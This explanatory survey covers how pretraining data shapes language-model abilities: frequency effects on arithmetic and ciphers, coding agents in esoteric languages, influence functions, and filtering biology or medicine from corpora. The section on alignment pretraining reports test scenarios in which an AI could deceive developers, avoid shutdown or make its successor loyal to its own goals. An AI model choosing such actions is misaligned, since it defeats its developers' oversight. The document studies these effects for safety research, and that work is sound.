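Direct exposure and secondary coverage therefore apply only to particular problems. For 23 × 18, direct exposure is training on a document that gives the answer, 414. Secondary coverage is training on a page that explains long multiplication or works through other products. A model that has learned to multiply can solve the problem from secondary coverage alone, so it shouldn't matter much how often the number 23 appears in its training data.

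### Common and rare numbers

In early models, accuracy at arithmetic depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in the pretraining data. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two solved examples in the prompt. GPT-J's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which appears less often in the Pile.

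The researchers summarised such differences as a performance gap, the accuracy on the most common tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth. The gap was 77.6 points for multiplication, where GPT-J got 35.9% of all the problems right, and 16.8 points for addition, where it got 88.2% right.

Small and round numbers are common and also easy to multiply, so some of the gap probably comes from difficulty rather than frequency. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and say that confounders may remain. The gap grew to 89.9 points when they ranked problems by how often the first number appears within five words of the answer. We would expect this increase if GPT-J had memorised products from multiplication tables, but easy products may also be common in text for other reasons.

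One task showed no gap between common and rare numbers. With 16 examples in the prompt, GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly for both. The task only requires adding a zero, and the model had apparently learned that rule well enough to apply it to any number.

### Common and rare ciphers

Ciphers allow a fairer comparison. A shift cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "Stay here!" into "Fgnl urer!". McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Embers of Autoregression* that the most common shifts in the C4 web corpus are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online message boards use 13.

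The researchers gave GPT-4 the same 100 English sentences, encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. They told it the shift and showed it one worked example. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Difficulty doesn't explain why it did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 3, since counting back two letters can't be harder than counting back three.

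When GPT-4 failed, it often produced a fluent sentence of its own. Given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also did worse when the right answer was unlikely text. On one cipher, its accuracy fell from 51% for ordinary sentences to 13% for jumbled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

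GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4, so frequency doesn't fully explain its performance. McCoy and colleagues point out that 13 appears mostly on forums, while 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. They suggest that GPT-4's training data had a different mix of documents than C4 does. Another possibility is that a model learns more from an explanation of a cipher than from a message written in it. If so, counting examples of a skill would underestimate how much a model learns from documents that explain it.

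GPT-4 also seems to have had the basic skill for decoding shift ciphers all along. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that the model could do the same steps almost perfectly with numbers instead of letters. With letters, its accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but jumped at a shift of 13.

### The same tests on reasoning models

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because models that reason before answering do far better on rare tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. Earlier models had done much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters.

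Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the words into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were ordinary sentences, but did better with 13 when the answers were unlikely sentences. It produced far more reasoning tokens for the rarer shift of 12, even when its accuracy was the same.

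*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that spell out a procedure for decoding. These prompts helped most with the less common shifts. Llama 3.1 405B improved noticeably, but GPT-4o got worse, often because it mixed up the positions of "s" and "t" in the alphabet. The prompts also helped two small reasoning models, o3-mini at low effort and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All four models are old, and the ciphers are probably too easy to show much about the latest ones.

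### Rare programming languages

Programming in obscure languages is a harder test of the same kind, because the skill is common and only the notation is rare. Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short programming problems for *EsoLang-Bench* and asked five models to solve them in five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play. The code-hosting site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

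The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the rare languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, although the prompts included each language's documentation. GPT-5.4 reached that score in Befunge-98, a language whose programs are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, when it was allowed to run its program and revise it up to five times. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

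Rarity and difficulty are confounded here, since the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose. GitHub project counts also don't match the scores very well. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet no model solved any problems in it. Many attempts failed because they contained visible characters, which the language doesn't allow.

A follow-up study shows that those scores poorly predict what the models can do with ordinary tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six models a workspace where they could edit files and test programs without limit. The researchers dropped one of the five languages because it ran too slowly. Across the other four, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Three of the six models now solved every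 problem in Whitespace.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest models often avoided writing the rare language themselves. They wrote a Python program that produced the code for them. On one problem, Opus first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck passed every test. The researchers also tried forbidding such generators, or requiring a different language for them:

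| How the model wrote Brainfuck | Opus 4.6, solved of 80 | GPT-5.4, solved of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 27 | 29 |
| With a Python generator | 64 | 79 |
| With a JavaScript generator | 63 | 77 |
| With a Rust generator | 55 | 79 |

GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the problems even by hand, compared with at most 6% in the earlier study, so unlimited testing alone helped a good deal. The generators helped further, and they depend on skill in common languages.

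Weaker models gained little from being told about this strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the Brainfuck problems with or without written advice, but 64 when the researchers supplied Python helper code that contained no solutions. The smaller Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 even with the code. Sonnet apparently needed help building the tools rather than advice on what to do.

Deleting every page about Brainfuck from a pretraining corpus would remove very little text and might make the language harder for a model to use. But if the model can read the documentation and run its code, most of what it needs comes from the huge number of pages about ordinary programming. So a subject's rarity in the corpus is poor evidence that a capable agent can't work in it.

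### How influence functions work

It is hard to count the documents that teach a skill, because they can show it in so many forms. Influence functions avoid the need to define such documents in advance. They start from an answer the model gave and estimate how its loss would have changed if a particular training document had been given slightly more weight. (The loss is the penalty, −log *p*, added up over the answer's tokens.)

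The estimate combines three quantities. The document's gradient, *g*_d, describes how the document's loss changes as the model's parameters change. The answer's gradient, *g*_a, does the same for the answer. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move, and so how strongly the other documents hold them in place. If the document's weight increases by a small amount ε, then

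change in the answer's loss ≈ −ε × *g*_aᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_d.

In a model with only one parameter, *g*_a, *g*_d and *H* are ordinary numbers. Suppose they are 2, 3 and 12. The answer's loss then changes by −ε × (2 × 3)/12, or −0.5ε, so more weight on the document makes the answer more probable. In a corpus of 1,000 documents, each has a weight of 1/1,000. Removing this one means setting ε to −1/1,000, which raises the loss by 0.0005. If *g*_a were −2, removing the document would lower the loss by the same amount.

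For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would be a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Researchers have to approximate it, for example by assuming that the model's layers don't interact. Even then, ranking a whole corpus for one question takes about as much computing as pretraining.

### Documents that show a procedure

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare factual questions with simple mathematical ones. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million documents from their pretraining data, each 512 tokens long (about 2.5 billion tokens in total). Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, or simple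 equations, and the models wrote out their steps.

The researchers ranked the documents by their influence on each answer and searched the top 500, or 0.01%, for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For the mathematical questions, they found it for only 7.4% and 0%, even when they counted cases where the steps appeared in separate documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the answer to at least one step, in a document that ranked below the top 500.

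The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to do the calculation. Documents that gave the method for finding a slope, as a formula or in code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others. This correlation was mostly absent between factual questions and between different kinds of mathematics.

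So models seem to learn to solve these problems mostly from secondary coverage. The JavaScript function doesn't state the answer to any of the questions, but it helps models answer all the slope questions. This is very different from the experiments on facts, where documents that don't state a fact usually do little to help models learn it.

On average, each document had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, after Ruis and colleagues allowed for how much information the answer contained. This does not mean that reasoning draws evenly on the whole corpus. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for a slightly greater share of the total positive influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones. They say this could be noise, or it could mean that a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it.

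A bigger limitation is that the models may have relied on rare documents missing from the sample. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the documents they did find were so clearly relevant and because similar-looking control questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't show the same correlations. Their estimates also leave out training after pretraining and the models' attention parameters, which control how information moves between tokens.

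Influence is only an estimate of what retraining would show. In a separate check, Ruis and colleagues retrained a model after removing influential documents from the data used for its later training. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random documents. This supports using influence to find groups of documents that matter. But Ruis and colleagues didn't repeat pretraining without the slope documents, and the models might well have learned to calculate slopes from other documents.

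### From guessing by fame to comparing

A model can start by answering based on popularity and learn the skill later. Chan and colleagues trained small models to compare countries by area. The models first chose the country with more mentions, then chose by position in the question (for example, always the first country), and finally compared the areas correctly.

To identify the phases, the researchers predicted the model's choices at each checkpoint from the ratio of the two countries' mentions, the ratio of their true areas and their order in the question. They then measured how much worse the prediction became when they left out each factor in turn. The models had 163 million parameters and trained on about 1.1 billion tokens, including some artificial sentences comparing countries.

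The share of artificial sentences in the text determined whether a model reached the last phase. At 0.01% or less, the models never learned to compare areas and kept choosing by position. At 0.1% they went through all three phases, and at 1% they went straight from guessing by popularity to comparing correctly. The popularity phase was almost the same in every case, peaking at about step 200 and fading by step 1,000.

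To test whether unequal frequency causes that phase, Chan and colleagues selected text in which the countries appear about equally often. When both the natural text and the artificial sentences were balanced this way, the popularity phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is good evidence that unequal frequency causes the phase, although choosing different passages also changed what the text was about. With the usual unequal frequencies, the models were still more accurate late in training if the right answer was the more common country.

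The same phases appeared in OLMo 2 models, which had no artificial sentences added to their training data. The researchers tested the 32-billion-parameter model on nine comparisons, such as countries' areas and people's birth years, asking for the larger value and then the smaller one. At the earliest checkpoint, popularity best explained the model's choices in 15 of the 18 cases. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where the more famous name is usually wrong, so partial knowledge alone doesn't explain the choices. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to compare areas after about 400 billion tokens and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion, but the two smaller models never did.

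Early in training, a football report that mentions Brazil can make the model more likely to call Brazil the larger of two countries, even though the report has no information about Brazil's area. The same right answer can therefore come from different documents at different points in training. Anyone who traces a capability to data first needs to check that the model has the capability and isn't guessing based on how famous an entity is.

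### Why small models miss rare tasks

Model size mattered in that experiment, and Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation. They argue that common tasks compete with rare ones for a model's limited capacity. In their simplified mathematical model, each task consists of features, which are patterns the model can learn. The value of learning feature *j* of task *k* is

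*u* = π_k × λ_kj,

where π_k is how often the task appears and λ_kj is how much the feature reduces the error on it. With room for *N* features, the best solution keeps the *N* with the highest values.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that each task's successive features reduce its error by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Weighted by how often each task appears, the common task's first four features reduce the overall error by 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the rare task's first feature reduces it by 0.05. A model with room for only four features learns nothing about the rare task, however long it trains. A model with room for five would also learn the rare task's first feature, because the common task's fifth reduces the overall error by only 0.04.

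Small models learn a little from each rare example but then lose it. Until a model has learned the common tasks well, training on them keeps making large changes to its parameters, which overwrite what it learned from the rare example. A larger model can learn the common tasks well enough that these changes become small, so it keeps more of what it learned from one rare example until the next. This would also help explain why models forget inserted facts between repetitions.

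The researchers tested this by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, with examples of two invented tasks mixed in. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 8 + 7 gives 3 on a 12-hour clock. The researchers trained the models on half of the 10,000 possible pairs and tested them on the rest, so memorising examples wasn't enough.

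Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare. The researchers also compared inserting one example in every batch with inserting 100 examples in every hundredth batch, which gives the same total. The models learned less well when the gaps were long. In another test, the 20-million-parameter model's updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, while the 1-billion-parameter model's updates had almost no overlap on average.

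This is good evidence that interference contributes, but the tasks were artificial and the largest model was small by current standards. Huang and colleagues present their account as one part of the explanation, alongside what a model can represent and how efficiently it learns. They note that later training can teach small models tasks they did not learn in pretraining. A small model's failure on a rare task is therefore weak evidence that the corpus lacks the documents a larger model would need to learn it.

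### Which skills can be traced to documents

Narrow skills that need an unusual convention are the easiest to trace to training data. GPT-4 succeeded with a cipher that shifts letters by 3 but not with one that shifts them by 2. This suggests that it depended on text about the first cipher, and a search could find that text. Researchers can trace a task with even more confidence if they inserted it into the training data themselves, because they can train the same model without it.

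A developer can trace a skill with a standard method, such as finding the slope of a line, to a kind of document but probably not to particular documents. Many pages teach the same formula, so deleting the hundred most influential ones might change nothing. The developer would have to remove all of these pages and retrain the model to find out how much they contributed to the skill.

General skills such as arithmetic, programming and planning are much harder to trace because models learn them from so many documents. A dangerous task may combine these skills with a few rare facts or methods. The rare parts may be traceable, but they can be less important than they look. In the programming language Brainfuck, the best agents succeeded mostly through skills they could have learned from ordinary Python. A search for pages about Brainfuck would have found none of the documents that taught those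 skills.

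## Filtering out a whole subject

Developers who want a model to lack a dangerous capability can rarely list all the documents that teach it. Data filtering instead removes text on a whole subject from the corpus before training. Such filtering also serves as a removal experiment that covers a subject rather than a single fact.

Most of these experiments use proxy knowledge, which is harmless or less harmful knowledge tested in place of dangerous knowledge. Proxy knowledge is safer to publish, and the models that researchers can afford to train several times are usually too weak for the dangerous tasks.

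### Removing one part of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on a full corpus and others on versions of it without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 expert-written questions about harmless biology close to the dangerous topics.

Their filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had picked out of papers on the sensitive topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus. About 92% of the web pages passed.
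2. A small neural network, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest, and the researchers removed those that scored above a low threshold.

Some runs skipped the second step and removed every document with at least two of the terms. Training had a main stage of 500 billion tokens of web pages and a final stage of 50 billion tokens, which included more scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the models with filtered data trained on a little of their text twice. Even the full filter added less than 1% to the computation.

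The researchers tested the proxy knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt listed four possible answers. In the cloze test, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers calculated a score for each of the four answers:

score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)/*n*,

where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the answer's *n* tokens. The answer with the highest score counted as the model's choice. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

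| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms only | Both steps | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both steps | Both steps | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both steps | Terms only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering lowered the cloze scores to about chance and left general ability about the same, as measured by the average of four standard tests. However, even the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge. It scored only 11 points above chance on the cloze test because the researchers had stopped training once it got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right. The same filter might leave a stronger model with more of this knowledge, but this experiment couldn't detect that.

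### Why multiple-choice scores fell less

On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues attribute such gaps to shortcuts, since a model that can compare four listed answers may find the right one from clues in the wording. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. Three larger models that saw only the answers got between 50% and 55%.

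The researchers therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, and the table gives scores for the other 868. This probably didn't remove every shortcut, since questions that only two of the models guessed correctly stayed in.

The dropped questions also show that shortcuts and knowledge are hard to separate. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right, while two filtered models got 49% and 57%. If clues in the wording had been enough to answer them, filtering out biology shouldn't have lowered the scores. A model apparently needs some familiarity with a subject to pick out the answer that sounds right.

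In another experiment that supports this, the researchers had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected scores on the proxy tests to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biology in general and so better at exploiting clues. If so, text about a subject can raise a multiple-choice score without stating any of the right answers. The rewriting may also have left some true facts in place.

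Unfamiliarity with the test format doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered for the sensitive terms, raised the scores of a filtered model and the unfiltered one by about 2 points each.

### What else the filter removed

The filter removed a lot of secondary coverage along with the technical papers. In a test on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of those on the target subject, but only 44% of what it flagged was on that subject. Even the two-step filter removed a news report about oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

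The drop in scores therefore doesn't show which of the removed documents mattered, but comparing the two versions of the filter gives a clue. In the final stage, filtering by terms alone removed 9.4% of documents, while using both steps removed 5.0%. The extra documents contained sensitive terms, but the neural network classified them as being about something else. Removing them made no consistent difference to the scores, so the models probably learned little from them that the tests measured. However, the cloze scores were already close to chance and could hardly have fallen further.

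The filtered models could still use this kind of information when someone gave it to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the summaries of research papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Answering questions about a technical passage is a general skill, which the models had learned from the rest of the corpus. A filtered model could therefore use a search tool to make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. The researchers point out that the model might then add little, because a person could use the same tool directly.

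The filtered models also resisted relearning the proxy knowledge in later training better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Some researchers treat such resistance as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, but in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that it is proof.

### Short passages in harmless documents

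A filter that keeps or removes whole documents can miss passages on the filtered subject when they appear in documents mostly about something else. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on English web pages, some of which contained a few words of French. One writer remarked that he was not the cleverest man in the world, and added "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". GPT-2 learned some basic French from scattered phrases like this. A filter that removes French documents would have kept that page because it is mostly in English. In this survey's terms, the page is direct exposure to one French sentence inside a document that looks irrelevant.

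Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether it helps to filter single tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a demanding test because the two subjects overlap so much. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

The experiment compared three ways to filter medicine out of the training data. Document filtering deleted whole pages on medicine. Loss masking left the medical tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, so the model could still use them as context for later words. Token removal masked the loss and also replaced each medical token with a marker, so the model never received the original word.

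To choose which tokens to remove, the researchers trained a classifier that reads the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They wanted it to mark whole phrases, such as all three words of "insert the catheter". They tried many thresholds on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. Token filtering could make a model as bad at predicting medical text as document filtering did, with less damage to its predictions of biology text.

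### How the effect grows with scale

The researchers summarise the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation used to train the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

If a filtered model takes 1,000 units of computation to train, and an unfiltered model predicts medical text equally well after 10, the slowdown is 100. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both figures grew with model size. Larger unfiltered models got much better at medicine, while filtered models improved more slowly.

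The figure of 7,000 is rough because it seems to rely on extending the unfiltered models' curve to models smaller than any the researchers trained. If the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model took only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. The measure also favours token filtering, because a model that never learns to predict medical words will do badly on medical text whatever else it has learned.

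Question-answering is a fairer test. After further training to answer questions, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and token filtering lowered scores on one of them more than document filtering did. When the models answered ordinary health questions in their own words, those trained with token filtering were right at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One answer began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Scores fell slightly on biology questions but not on other subjects.

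These results suggest that the models learned a good deal from medical passages in documents on other subjects. Someone who labels whole documents would mark those documents as secondary coverage or irrelevant, and would overestimate how much a model can learn from talk about a subject. After the researchers removed these passages too, the models could learn little medicine from the remaining biology and general text. However, the classifier marked medical words whether or not the sentence stated a medical fact. In a news report about a disease in Syria, for example, it would ideally mark both the disease's name and how people catch it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of medical facts from that of medical talk.

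When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a slight increase in errors made the filter much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. One would expect this if the first few exposures teach a model the most, as they did in Gaber and colleagues' experiments with invented facts. A developer can compensate for a poor classifier by removing more text, but the model then does somewhat worse on everything else.

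The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A simple program reading their internal states could tell medical words from other words almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but it did worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that the models had mostly learned to separate words they had trained on from words they hadn't.

They also warn that the trend with scale may not continue. Some text may help a model with medicine without containing medical knowledge, and a filter that looks for such knowledge would miss it. A sufficiently capable model might also learn a great deal from the few passages the filter misses, which would make filtering less effective for the largest models.

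### What neighbouring subjects teach

Researchers can also test secondary coverage by comparing filters of different widths. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Data Filtering*, using models of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only articles labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the text. Their strong filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. Both models trained for the same number of steps on the remaining articles.

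The model with the strong filter was worse at predicting biology articles, so the articles on related subjects must have helped the other model with biology. Some of this help probably came from biology in those articles. The researchers gave each article only the label that Wikipedia's topic classifier scored highest, so an article on a disease could count as medicine and still state many biological facts.

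The reverse effect is clearer evidence of secondary coverage. The weak filter kept all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, yet the model trained on the filtered data predicted articles on these subjects worse than a model trained on everything. The biology articles had evidently helped with these related subjects, though perhaps only by making their vocabulary more familiar.

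The strong filter was only slightly more effective than the weak one, and it did much more damage to the related subjects, which a developer might want to keep. To predict biology as well as the unfiltered model, the weakly filtered model needed further training on 85 million tokens of biology, and the strongly filtered model needed 92 million.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tried to confine the knowledge to one part of the model instead of removing the text. They reserved a small share of each layer's parameters for biology, and training on articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model. On related subjects, its predictions were better than those of the strongly filtered model but worse than those of the weakly filtered one. It had apparently kept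 much of the medicine and chemistry in the related articles while losing more of the biology. The method used about 5% more computation.

It works partly because unlabelled text tends to change the same parameters as labelled text. The researchers showed this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Ordinary filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that related methods closely match the abilities of filtered models at several sizes after a single training run.

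### Learning from the text that remains

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) argue more generally in *DETER* that any rule for removing text is an estimate of which text teaches the subject. What a model learns depends on all the remaining text throughout training, so it may still learn the subject however carefully the developer chose the rule.

Their own filtered models are consistent with this. They also used medicine as the proxy and removed the most medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus. Their largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model that had trained on roughly a billion tokens of strongly medical text. The filtered model had presumably learned most of what it needed from biology, chemistry and general writing, and lacked mainly the vocabulary and style of medical papers. But predicting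 a paper's text is easier than answering a medical question, so the filtered model may still have lacked many medical facts.

The filtered Wikipedia models needed far more biology text to catch up. With the weak filter, catching up took 85 million tokens, more than half of the biology text the filter had removed. The difference may come from the corpora, since the open web contains much more writing on related subjects than Wikipedia does. But the models, subjects and training methods also differed, so this is a guess.

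*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) supports the argument with other subjects, including the programming language Rust. Models trained without a subject learned it later than unfiltered models, but once the text was restored, they needed only a few per cent of the usual amount to learn it. General training had apparently given them most of what they needed. Filtering can therefore keep a model from knowing a subject but leave it well prepared to learn it.

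Changing other text can also remove more than a developer intends. In *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a very small model lost a rare grammatical rule after the surrounding corpus changed, even though every example of the rule remained. The rule was that a character's name should override the more common pronoun. If this happens in larger models, a lost ability doesn't prove that the developer removed the documents that taught it.

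### Whether talk about a behaviour teaches it

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which removing toxic text from the corpus made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suggest that filtering can suppress precise scientific knowledge because only a small share of documents contains it, whereas a general tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on particular facts.

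In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how writing about AI systems affects the behaviour of models trained on it. The web contains a lot of such writing, including science fiction about machines that turn on people and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. A model that learns from these texts how an AI typically behaves might behave that way when told that it is an AI. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means pursuing goals the developers didn't intend.

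They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first trained on an ordinary corpus. For the second, they removed text about AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and beings, which together made up about 9% of the main corpus. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary corpus plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the text. These documents showed AI systems facing a difficult choice, and the systems behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. The documents took many forms, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

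The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers based the invented documents on 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question, and wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

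| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Without text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| With added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

For the questions with matching documents, the model was trained on thousands of accounts of an AI making the right choice in a similar situation, which is close to training on the answers. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions is better evidence that the model learned something general about how an AI behaves.

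Documents about bad behaviour had much less effect, and none on the questions without matching documents. So the experiment only partly supports the idea that models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training data. The model trained on these documents chose the misaligned action about half the time, which could mean that it had no preference or that it had strong preferences that cancelled out across questions.

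Removing text about AI lowered the misaligned share by 14 to 18 points, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse on this test. The filter also removed favourable and neutral writing, so the result doesn't show which kind was responsible. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and doing both gave about the same result as adding the examples alone.

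### What survived later training

After pretraining, developers train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before releasing them. This further training could erase what the models learned from stories about AI. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on comparisons of better and worse answers.

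Much of the difference remained. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose pretraining included documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the ordinary corpus. However, the model whose pretraining included documents about misaligned AI now also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. A developer who judged the documents by their effect right after pretraining would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which ones to remove.

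The documents also worked when they were added only in the last 1% of pretraining. After the further training, the misaligned share was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents appeared throughout, although the late version used less than a tenth as much invented text. This fits the finding from the Pythia models that the most recent text leaves the strongest trace. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points.

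All these percentages come from single questions with two listed answers. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the answers, which guards against a model always choosing the first one. But the misaligned answers may be recognisable by shared wording, as right answers in WMDP-Bio can be by their length, and a model could learn to avoid that wording without learning much about behaviour. The researchers also trained only one model on each version of the corpus, so some of the smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs.

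Choosing an answer is also different from acting on it. The test measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would do when given both options. These models were too weak for long tasks with tools, where a system has to notice for itself that it could deceive someone or avoid being shut down.

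## Deciding which data a dangerous capability came from

Suppose testers find that a new model can answer expert questions about a dangerous virus, and someone blames one collection of scientific papers. This is an attribution, a claim that particular training data caused a particular ability. It could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Four different claims

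Let *P* be the papers and *R* the rest of the corpus's text on the virus. Let *A*(*X*) be the score of a model trained on all the unrelated text plus *X*, and let *t* be the score at which the testers call a model dangerous. The original model scored *A*(*P* + *R*), which was at least *t*. The accuser might mean any of these:

1. The papers were present, so the model trained on them.
2. The papers were sufficient. A model trained without the other text on the virus would still have reached the threshold, so *A*(*P*) ≥ *t*.
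3. The papers were necessary. A model trained without them would have fallen short, so *A*(*R*) < *t*.
4. Removing the papers would lower the score by a stated amount, *A*(*P* + *R*) − *A*(*R*).

A search of the corpus can show only whether the papers were in it. Their presence is weak evidence that the capability came from them, since Llama 3.1 trained on a full copy of *Sandman Slim* and could reproduce almost none of it. Inserting the papers into the training data can test whether they are enough to produce the capability. Removing them and retraining can test whether the capability depended on them and measure how much they contributed. Feldman's definition of memorisation applies this last measurement to a single training example.

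The last three claims also depend on the model's size, the test and the training recipe. For example, papers that are enough for a large model to learn the capability may teach a small model nothing.

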